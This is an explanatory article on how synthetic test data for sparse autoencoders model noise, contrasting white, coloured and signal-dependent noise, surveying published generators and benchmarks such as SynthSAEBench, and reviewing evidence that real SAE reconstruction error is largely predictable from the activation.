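# White noise and structured error in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

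## What is a synthetic dictionary test, and where can noise enter it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can understand. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, for every word or word fragment (token) the model reads. This list is called an activation vector, or activation. A single number in it rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso,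 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

An SAE has to find such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Each output is a latent, and a latent with a positive value is active. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by a direction that belongs to that latent and adds everything up, with another bias, into a reconstruction x̂:

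z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The dictionary is the set of learned directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Training minimises the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², often with a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per input. The TopK SAE, a common design, needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

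Nothing in this loss rewards the SAE for finding the right directions, and nobody could write such a term for a language model because nobody knows what the right directions are. In a synthetic dictionary test, researchers choose the directions themselves. They write a program, the generator, that plants known directions (the true features) and mixes them into artificial activations. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare its dictionary with the planted features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call their benchmark of 16,384 planted features a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the superposition picture is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing does not show that an SAE will work on a real model, since the generator's assumptions, including one about noise, may not hold there.

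### The generator

With a place for noise, the generator is

x = Dc + b + n

Here x is the artificial activation, a vector with M entries. D is a matrix with M rows and N columns, and each column dᵢ is a true feature, normally of length 1. N is usually larger than M. The vector c holds the strengths of the N features on this sample, and nearly all of them are zero. The fixed vector b is added to every sample. The last term, n, is a random vector drawn anew for each sample, and it represents anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of features. Several published SAE generators set n to zero. The noise term is older than SAEs. *Sparse and spurious* (2014), a study of classical dictionary learning, allowed for bounded noise and for outliers, which are training vectors that may have nothing to do with the dictionary.

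As an illustration, take two dimensions and three features, with b = 0 and

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

On one sample, feature 1 fires at strength 2 and feature 3 at strength 1, so c = (2, 0, 1). Without noise, the activation is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Adding the noise vector n = (0.1, −0.2) gives (2.7, 0.6).

Even in this small example, the clean sample has a second description, 2.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₂, which is just as exact and sparse but uses the wrong feature. For the noisy sample, someone who knows that features 1 and 3 are active can solve for strengths that fit it perfectly, but gets 2.25 and 0.75 instead of the true 2 and 1. The reconstruction error is zero, so the noise has gone into the coefficients. In higher dimensions, only part of the noise can go there. If k features are active in M dimensions and the noise is equally strong in all directions, the best-fitting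 coefficients absorb on average k/M of its energy. For 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the sizes in SynthSAEBench, that is about 4%.

### Scoring reconstruction and recovery

The standard score for reconstruction is explained variance, where E means an average over samples:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

The ratio on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Both can be computed on real activations because neither requires knowing the true features.

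Computing a recovery score requires the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) define it in *Position*, pairs learned directions one to one with true ones so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages that similarity over the pairs. An absolute cosine of 1 means two directions are the same or exactly opposite, and 0 means they are at right angles. The pairing covers only the smaller of the two sets. SynthSAEBench recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features, so an SAE could in principle score a perfect 1 there with three quarters of the features missing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another convention, which counts a true feature as recovered when its cosine similarity with the best-matching latent exceeds a threshold.

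A latent should fire at the right times as well as point in the right direction. The F1 score measures this timing by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fired, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

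A second example shows how much these scores can differ. It keeps d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), drops the third feature, and adds no noise. Feature 2 fires on every sample at strength 1, and feature 1 fires on half of them at strength 2, so the data consist of two points, (0, 1) and (2, 1). The example compares a TopK SAE that holds the true directions with one that holds (0, 1) and the mixture (0.894, 0.447), which points at the second data point. Each SAE uses its own directions as encoder weights, with no biases.

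| | True directions, k = 2 | True directions, k = 1 | Mixed directions, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FVU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean F1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

At k = 1, the wrong dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly while the right one loses half the variance, so training would produce the wrong one. Its MCC of 0.95 also overstates how good it is, because in two dimensions every direction lies within 45 degrees of an axis.

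The same thing happens at larger sizes. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and allowed the SAE only 5 active latents. The trained SAE's latents mixed correlated features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built from the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no noise. When all features were equally frequent, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real models, all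 four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs reach zero error in the extreme case where all the data lie along one line. Two latents can lean away from that line by the same angle on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel and their sum lies exactly on the line. Both the angle and the plane in which they lean can vary, so two of these SAEs can have active directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

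Reconstruction does determine the features under certain conditions. Song and colleagues adapt a uniqueness theorem from dictionary learning, which says that two dictionaries agree up to order and scale if both reproduce the data exactly with k active features per sample, no two k-sparse codes give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations of features. In their small noiseless test, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active, a TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. The two-point data above do not meet the coverage condition, because feature 1 never appears alone. Adding the noise n violates the exact-reproduction condition, because even the true dictionary generally cannot reproduce the noisy samples exactly with k features, so the theorem as stated no longer applies.

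### White, coloured and signal-dependent noise

How much harm the noise n does depends on its shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. For a noise vector with two entries, Σ has their variances on its diagonal and their covariance in the other two positions. The variance of the noise along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu.

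Here are two covariance matrices for the two-dimensional example:

```
white:   0.04  0.00      coloured:   0.04  0.03
         0.00  0.04                  0.03  0.04
```

White noise, also called isotropic noise, has the same variance in every direction, here 0.04, and does not depend on the signal it is added to. Coloured noise has more variance in some directions than in others, here 0.07 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.01 perpendicular to it. Along the third feature of the first example, (0.6, 0.8), the coloured noise has variance of about 0.069, so a detector for that feature receives about 1.7 times as much noise variance as it would with white noise. Yet both kinds of noise have variance 0.04 in each coordinate and 0.08 in total. An SAE that reconstructed the clean signal exactly and left out all the noise would therefore have the same FVU with either kind, even though they affect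 individual features quite differently.

"Gaussian" describes a separate property, the bell-shaped distribution of the values, and Gaussian noise can have any covariance matrix. Noise that adds either 0.2 or −0.2 to each coordinate by independent coin flips has exactly the white matrix above but is not Gaussian. In SAE papers, "Gaussian noise" nearly always means noise that is both Gaussian and white, which may be why people confuse the two terms.

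Signal-dependent noise varies with the activation it is added to. Its size may change, for instance when strong activations have more noise than weak ones, or its average direction may change. A consistent shrinkage, n = −0.1·Dc, is an extreme case in which c completely determines the noise. This kind of dependence can be invisible in the overall covariance matrix Σ. If noise has variance 0.01 in every direction on weak samples and 0.07 on strong ones, and the two are equally common, the pooled matrix is 0.04·I, the same as for white noise with variance 0.04. Checking whether noise is white therefore requires comparing it with the signal as well as examining Σ.

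### Four things that go by the name of noise

So far, noise has meant n, a term in the activation. SAE research also uses the word for other things, and a generator without n can still contain many of them.

Noise can enter through variation in a feature's strength. In SynthSAEBench, a feature that fires gets the strength ReLU(μ + σε), where ε is a Gaussian random number, μ and σ are that feature's typical strength and spread, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This noise only moves the activation along the feature's own direction, so the sample remains an exact sparse sum. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread, MCC went up and F1 went down for every SAE they tried. They suggest that greater variation makes a direction stand out better, while the weakest firings get lost among the overlaps with other features.

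Those overlaps are superposition noise. Suppose an observer reads off feature i by projecting the activation onto dᵢ. With n = 0 and b = 0 the result is

dᵢ·x = cᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢ·dⱼ) cⱼ

and the sum on the right is interference from the other active features. In the clean sample (2.6, 0.8) from the first illustration, the readings for the three features are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, and the true strengths are 2, 0 and 1. Feature 2 seems to be present and is not. The noise vector (0.1, −0.2) shifts these readings by at most 0.2, which is small next to the interference. High dimension helps, because the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/M, but it does not make the problem vanish. With 33 other features active at a strength of 4.5 in 768 dimensions, roughly the SynthSAEBench setting, the interference has a typical size of 4.5 × √(33/768) ≈ 0.9. That is a fifth of the signal, from a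 generator that adds no noise.

Whether interference behaves like ordinary noise depends on which features fire together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, find that it is unstructured and nearly uncorrelated with the signal when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features are correlated, interference can help reconstruct them. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which words occur in Wikipedia passages, and it arranged the words so that the presence of "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that when a model lacks room to keep correlated features apart, it tends to place them so that they reinforce each other.

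Superposition noise also differs from n in that a good enough decoding procedure can remove it. It is fully determined by D and c, and if c is sparse enough, the exact strengths can be worked out from x. An ordinary SAE encoder cannot always do this. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must fail on some sparse codes even where theory guarantees a solution, because its N outputs before the nonlinearity can vary in only M dimensions. A stronger encoder does not guarantee recovery either. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next. In SynthSAEBench, these SAEs' explained variance rose as the planted features overlapped more, but their MCC and F1 fell, because they used the overlap to fit the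 activations without finding the features.

Finally, "noise" can mean the SAE error, x − x̂, which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This may include n, if there was any, and it also includes features that the dictionary lacks and wrong directions or strengths for features that it has. Even with a noise-free generator there will be some SAE error, and often a lot. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, it was around 30% of the variance.

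This error is the only one of the four that anyone can measure directly on real activations, and it is not random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines it as SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x), so a trained SAE gives the same error every time it receives the same activation. (BatchTopK SAEs are a partial exception. During training they select active latents across a whole batch, so the error on one input depends on the others, but afterwards a fixed threshold replaces this selection.) In a generator, the same c with a fresh n gives a different x. For a real SAE, "noise" means what the sparse model leaves out, like a residual in regression, and doesn't imply that the language model is random. A fixed function can still be complicated enough to look random to any simple predictor, so whether white noise is a fair stand-in for the error has to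 be measured. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation predicts much of it.

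## Which noise do published generators add, and why?

Of twelve fully synthetic generators that SAE researchers published between 2024 and 2026, ten add no random noise. The other two add noise, but their descriptions give only its amount, which suggests that it is white. None adds coloured noise. The common claim that the artificial activations in synthetic SAE tests contain white Gaussian noise is therefore mostly false of SAE research, although it is true of classical dictionary learning, the older field these tests come from. This count is based on the published equations and descriptions, and a paper's code can differ from them.

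### Generators for sparse autoencoders

Most of the ten noise-free generators use random directions as features and add up a few of them for each sample. They differ mainly in size and in what the researchers wanted to study. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were, with about 60 features active at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler generator that sums three random features. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed the feature strengths with a matrix to make the features correlated, then trained a small autoencoder on the result and used its hidden layer as the activations.

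In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) add a vector with one large entry to the sparse sum. It imitates coordinates that are large on every input in some real models. The vector is the same for every sample, so it contributes nothing to the noise covariance Σ and belongs to b in x = Dc + b + n.

Two of the generators add noise. Engels and colleagues tried several amounts of Gaussian noise in theirs. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) builds artificial time series by sliding short patterns (kernels) along 1,000 time steps, and compares clean data with a setting it calls high-noise.

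| Generator | Dimensions | True features | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8 | 16 | none |
| Song and colleagues | 8 | 16 | none |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong* | 20 to 100 | 5 or 50 | none |
| Simon and colleagues | 50 | 100 | none (constant offset) |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | 64 | 256 | none |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | none |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 128 | 4,096 | none |
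| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | none |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 16,384 | none |
| Engels and colleagues | 4,000 | 100,000 | Gaussian, several levels including zero |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* | 1,000 | kernels | σ = 0 or 0.5 |

The twelfth generator, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), adds no noise either, because its data have to satisfy the assumptions of the paper's theory exactly. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues tested also requires exact data. SynthSAEBench omits noise to rule out one explanation for SAE failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that when SAEs fail on language models, a common response is that real activations may not be sums of linear features. If the artificial activations are exactly such sums, any failure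 must come from the SAE or its training.

This is a reason to trust failures on noise-free data, but not successes. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with an optimisation that searches for the best sparse code for each sample separately, and recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings. The data were hard even without noise. With equally frequent features, the average cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. But on noise-free data, the true features always provide an exact sparse code for the search to find. A harder search can mislead even then. The Matching Pursuit SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on SynthSAEBench fitted the overlaps between features instead of finding the features. Noise gives a thorough search something else to fit, and the 16 settings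 do not test for that. Choi and colleagues' method also gave more consistent dictionaries across training runs on real models, which is encouraging, though two runs can learn the same wrong direction.

A generator could have a perfect noise term and still be unrealistic because of D. Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from random vectors, removed known features, and tested how well a linear map could account for what was removed. Even with no noise, the explained variance followed a parabola where they expected a straight line. They suspect the cause is the random directions, which lack the structure of real SAE dictionaries, and they got better behaviour from data built out of an SAE's own latents.

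*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) also uses white noise, but adds it to the dictionary D rather than to activations. To imitate imperfect learning, the paper builds artificial dictionaries from noisy copies of planted features, adding an independent Gaussian vector with covariance (ε²/d)·I to each direction, where d is the dimension. The added vector has a length of about ε, so in high dimensions a copy with ε = 0.3 has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96 with the original.

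### SynthSAEBench in detail

SynthSAEBench is the most elaborate of these generators, and its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, is meant as a common benchmark. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. The features start as random unit vectors, and 100 steps of optimisation push them apart. A feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

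The generator makes an activation in four steps.

1. It decides which features fire. Each feature has a base firing probability, which falls with its rank i roughly as 1/√i, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that gives the right probability. The Gaussian numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to fire together. The correlations come from a matrix with 25 random factors of scale 0.1, which makes a typical correlation about 0.1² × √25 = 0.05.

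2. It draws strengths from the formula given earlier, ReLU(μ + σε). The mean μ falls from 5.0 for the most common features to 4.0 for the rarest, and the spread σ is a different random number for each feature, usually below 1.

3. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, and each feature in them has four children, down to three levels below the root. That gives 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features, with the remaining 5,504 outside any tree. A child can fire only if its parent fires, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of the same parent can fire, as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. These rules would make the lower levels too rare, so the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate.

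4. It adds up the firing features and a fixed vector b of length 0.5.

On average 34 features are active, and the activations have a mean length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these lengths to match layer 10 of Pythia-160M, another small open model. The sparse features account for almost all of the length, since 34 features of strength 4.5 at right angles would give 4.5 × √34 ≈ 26. A real activation of length 28 also contains whatever SAEs fail to reconstruct, but the generator matches the total length and assigns all of it to the features.

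Suppose 10% of the energy (squared length) of these activations were noise. The mean energy is 28² + 5² ≈ 809, so the noise would have an energy of 81. Spread evenly over 768 dimensions, it would have a standard deviation of √(81/768) ≈ 0.32 in any one direction. Interference between the features already disturbs the reading of a single feature by about 0.9, so white noise of this size would add little. If the same energy were confined to 77 of the 768 dimensions, a feature lying within them would receive noise with a standard deviation of about 1.0, more than the interference. Adding only white noise to SynthSAEBench could therefore wrongly suggest that noise of any kind hardly matters.

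Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they don't know the right settings for real models, and that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include. Their choices already affect other work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k to check whether popular scores for real SAEs track true quality, so those conclusions also rest on data without noise.

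### The classical recovery tests

The custom of adding white Gaussian noise comes from classical dictionary learning, which researchers developed largely for images and other signals. They tested algorithms much as SAE researchers do, by planting a dictionary and counting how many of its directions, or atoms, the algorithm found. The best-known algorithm, K-SVD, alternates between finding sparse codes for a fixed dictionary and updating the atoms one at a time with a matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition.

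The amount of noise in the tests is given as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal's energy divided by the noise's energy. The ratio is often expressed in decibels (ten times its base-10 logarithm), so the noise has a tenth of the signal's energy at 10 dB, a hundredth at 20 dB and a thousandth at 30 dB.

One set-up recurs, with 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,500 signals. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) uses it with white Gaussian noise from about 10 dB down to none. *Overcomplete Dictionary Learning with Jacobi Atom Updates* (2015) takes it over from earlier experiments and reports these percentages of recovered atoms for a fast version of K-SVD:

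| Atoms per signal | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 |

The noise makes almost no difference at 20 dB or above. At 10 dB, its effect depends on how many atoms each signal contains, and recovery collapses when there are five. *Multi-modal dictionary learning for image separation with application in art investigation* (2016) finds a similar pattern in a different problem, with poor recovery at 15 dB or below and recovery of up to 96.78% above 20 dB.

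These noise levels are low compared with the error of real SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs explained about 85% of the variance of real activations. If the other 15% were all noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, or 7.5 dB, which is noisier than any column of the table. Some of that 15% surely comes from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so 7.5 dB understates the signal-to-noise ratio of the activations. Even so, the classical result that noise rarely matters comes from a range of noise levels that may not include those of real SAEs.

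Other classical tests differ more in dictionary size than in noise. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) plants 60 atoms in 30 dimensions and adds white Gaussian noise at various levels. *Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning* (2016) plants 10 atoms in 100 dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 to 0.1. *Dictionary learning* (2018) plants 192 atoms in 128 dimensions, with noise of variance 1/(16 × 128) in each dimension. For a signal of energy 1, the total noise energy is 1/16, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 dB. This test also replaces 5% of the signals with pure noise and counts an atom as recovered only at a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

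*ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014) uses the 50-atom set-up again but adds Laplacian noise as well as Gaussian noise, and reports that its algorithm is similarly robust to both. Laplacian noise produces more extreme values, but it is still white if it is independent across coordinates and has equal variance in each. None of these seven tests is described as adding noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

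Noise can make recovery easier. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) tested an algorithm called ITKrM from random starting dictionaries, with 20 runs per setting. With 12 atoms per signal, ITKrM recovered more than 99% of the atoms from clean signals but found the complete dictionary in only one run. With noise, it found the complete dictionary in every run. The paper calls this a dithering effect, after the practice of deliberately adding a little noise to a signal. A plausible explanation is that the noise helps the algorithm escape poor solutions.

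The theory of dictionary learning relies on white noise less than the experiments do. *Sparse and spurious* allows bounded noise and outliers. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct the data with errors below a fixed length and some further conditions hold. The theorem limits only the length of the error, so the error may be coloured or depend on the signal.

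SAE researchers seem to have taken the planted dictionary from dictionary learning but left out the noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their generator as an extension of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which a biased coin flip determines whether each feature fires and a Gaussian number sets its strength. That model describes only the coefficients c. Song and colleagues also cite the conventions of dictionary learning for their generator, x = Dc, which has no noise term.

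### Why white noise is the default

Convenience is part of the reason, since white noise needs only one number, σ. There is also a mathematical reason, which concerns SAEs even when the generator adds no noise. Suppose n is white Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of M dimensions. The probability density of an activation x, given the dictionary and the strengths, and its negative logarithm are

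p(x | D, c) = (2πσ²)^(−M/2) · exp(−‖x − Dc − b‖² / 2σ²)

−log p(x | D, c) = ‖x − Dc − b‖² / 2σ² + constant

For a fixed σ, the D, b and c that make the data most probable are the ones with the smallest squared error. Minimising squared error is therefore maximum likelihood under white Gaussian noise. (This treats the strengths c as unknowns to fit along with D. Maximum likelihood for D alone would average over all possible strengths, which is a harder calculation.)

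The sparsity penalty also depends on the assumed noise. O'Neill and colleagues give the classical objective as squared error plus λ‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. This objective follows from assuming Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a prior under which large strengths are exponentially unlikely, with probability proportional to exp(−‖c‖₁/s) for some scale s. Multiplying the negative log posterior by 2σ² gives λ = 2σ²/s, so the penalty should go to zero as the noise does. An SAE with a fixed L1 penalty therefore corrects for noise even when the data has none, which makes its strengths too small. Choi and colleagues correct this shrinkage by refitting the strengths of the selected features without the penalty.

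With coloured Gaussian noise, the squared error gives way to a weighted version. Writing e = x − Dc − b, the quantity to minimise is

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

which penalises an error less in directions where the noise is strong. The coloured matrix of the first section had variance 0.07 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.01 perpendicular to it. An error of length 0.2 costs 0.04/0.07 ≈ 0.57 along the diagonal and 0.04/0.01 = 4 across it. Ordinary squared error charges 0.04 for both. If the noise also depends on the signal, Σ changes with c, and a further term, log det Σ, no longer drops out as a constant.

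A researcher can train with squared error without believing the noise is white. If the active features are known, least squares estimates their strengths correctly on average, as long as the noise has mean zero whatever the signal. Under coloured noise, the estimates are only less precise than they could be. Squared error is riskier when the dictionary is being learned, because the loss then also determines which directions are worth representing.

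Two older statistical methods, probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis, differ in the noise they assume. Both describe data as x = Wz + μ + n, where z contains a few Gaussian factors, the columns of W are their directions, μ is the mean and n is the noise. Probabilistic PCA gives the noise the same variance σ² in every coordinate, so the covariance of the data is WWᵀ + σ²I. Factor analysis lets each coordinate have its own noise variance, so the covariance is WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of those variances.

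Suppose the data have three coordinates. The first two share a factor of variance 1, and each has independent noise of variance 0.1. The third is pure noise with variance 5. Probabilistic PCA with one factor fits that factor to the third coordinate, because its variance of 5 exceeds the 2.1 along the direction that the first two share. Factor analysis can set the noise variances in Ψ to (0.1, 0.1, 5) and use its one factor for what the first two coordinates share.

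Like probabilistic PCA, an SAE trained with squared error reduces its error more by reconstructing a high-variance direction than a low-variance one, even if the first is noise and the second is a feature. Sparsity offers some protection, since dense noise is hard to describe with a few latents, but squared error does not distinguish noise from features. Factor analysis would not fully solve the problem either, because it assumes that noise is independent between coordinates. In the coloured example above, it would have to put the covariance of 0.03 between the two coordinates into W, as if it were a factor.

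## How much of the real error can be predicted from the input?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the error of a real SAE depends on the activation by trying to predict the error from the activation using only linear regression. At the middle layers of the models they studied, the regression predicted most of the variation in the size of the error and about half of the error vector itself.

### Models, SAEs and data

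They studied three small open language models: Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) They took 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The Gemma Scope SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero unless it exceeds its own threshold. The Llama Scope SAEs are TopK SAEs with k = 50.

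Gemma Scope has SAEs of many widths (numbers of latents) and many L0 values at a few layers, especially layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. Most of the results on width and L0 come from those two layers. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer, so it is useful only for comparing layers.

The text was 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage to keep position from affecting the results, since SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left 300 × 824 = 247,200 activations. They fitted each regression to 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000 or so. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

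Overfitting cannot explain high scores here. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a regression with an intercept has 3,585 coefficients, with about 42 samples for each. If the target were unrelated to the activation, R² on new samples would be about −0.02.

Engels and colleagues chose the 150,000 activations at random, so almost every passage must have supplied tokens to both sides of the split. Tokens from one passage share a topic and a style, and a regression with thousands of coefficients could fit patterns specific to these 300 passages. The scores therefore measure how well the regression predicts error on new tokens from passages it was fitted on, and they might be somewhat lower on new passages.

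### The size of the error

Write e(x) = x − Sae(x) for the SAE error on activation x. The first regression looks for the vector a that minimises

E( aᵀx − ‖e(x)‖² )²

where the target is a single number per token, the squared length of the error. (The regressions also have intercepts, which the formulas here leave out.)

A linear function can predict the squared length of an activation vector x if x is a sum of features that switch on and off. Suppose the features are at right angles and feature i, with unit direction dᵢ, always fires at the same strength sᵢ. The squared length of x is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. If a = Σ sᵢdᵢ over all features, aᵀx equals this sum. With two features of strengths 2 and 3, both aᵀx and the squared length are 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are.

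If the strengths vary, the prediction gets worse, though not necessarily by much. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the squared length, but their formula gives 6/√44 ≈ 0.90 (R² ≈ 0.82). On real activations, they found that a linear function of x predicts ‖x‖² almost perfectly.

Engels and colleagues report an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 for the squared length of the SAE error, for every combination of width, L0, layer and model. In their results by layer, for SAEs with an L0 of about 50, that range fits most SAEs but not those at either end of a model. R² is low in the first few layers, rises quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, dips slightly after the middle, and drops steeply in the last few layers. One or two SAEs had an R² of zero or less, which Engels and colleagues attribute to numerical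 problems in the regression.

The error size is less predictable for wider SAEs and for sparser ones (those with a lower L0). At some layers, it is also less predictable when L0 is very high.

An R² of 90% means that the regression accounts for 90% of the variation in the error's squared length across tokens, not 90% of the length itself. If every token had nearly the same error length, R² could be low even though guessing one constant length would be almost right.

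Engels and colleagues tested whether simpler inputs could predict the error size as well as the full activation does, since some tokens may be harder than others and long activations may have large errors. At each layer of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents, they tried the identity of the token, the length of the activation, the number of active latents, and the language model's loss. All four predicted the error size much worse than the activation did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. This exception fits other evidence that very early layers mostly process each token separately. Token identity is also the most demanding comparison, because each of the other three inputs is a single number, while the activation has 3,584.

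### From a small SAE to a large one

Another of the regressions does not use the activation at all. It takes the squared error of one SAE and tries to predict the squared error of a wider SAE on the same token, by choosing the number c that minimises

E( c·‖e₁(x)‖² − ‖e₂(x)‖² )²

where e₁ is the error of the smaller SAE and e₂ that of the larger one. Engels and colleagues ran it on pairs of SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60 and widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents. R² was high overall, and lower for pairs that were further apart in width.

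Because this regression fits only a slope and an intercept, it mainly measures whether the two SAEs have large errors on the same tokens. They mostly do, even though the largest SAE has 64 times as many latents as the smallest. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to predict roughly which tokens a large one will reconstruct badly, without training the large one, although fitting c does require it. Long activations could produce some of this agreement if they had large errors in every SAE, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because activation length was a much worse predictor.

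### The error vector

Predicting the error vector means predicting its direction as well as its size. The regression looks for the square matrix b that minimises

E‖ b·x − e(x) ‖²

For Gemma 2 9B, this means 3,584 regressions, one for each entry of the error, and the reported R² is their average. It ranges from 15% to 72% across the SAEs tested. Engels and colleagues show these results for layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the range is 30% to 72%.

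R² for the error vector falls as the SAE gets wider and as L0 rises, whereas error size usually becomes easier to predict as L0 rises. Both trends can hold because neither kind of predictability implies the other. Suppose the error on each token is either v or −v, and no linear function of x can predict the sign. Suppose also that the length of v is linear in x, and that the squared length is close to linear over the range of the data. The regression would then predict the size well but could not predict the vector at all. The example in the next subsection shows the reverse.

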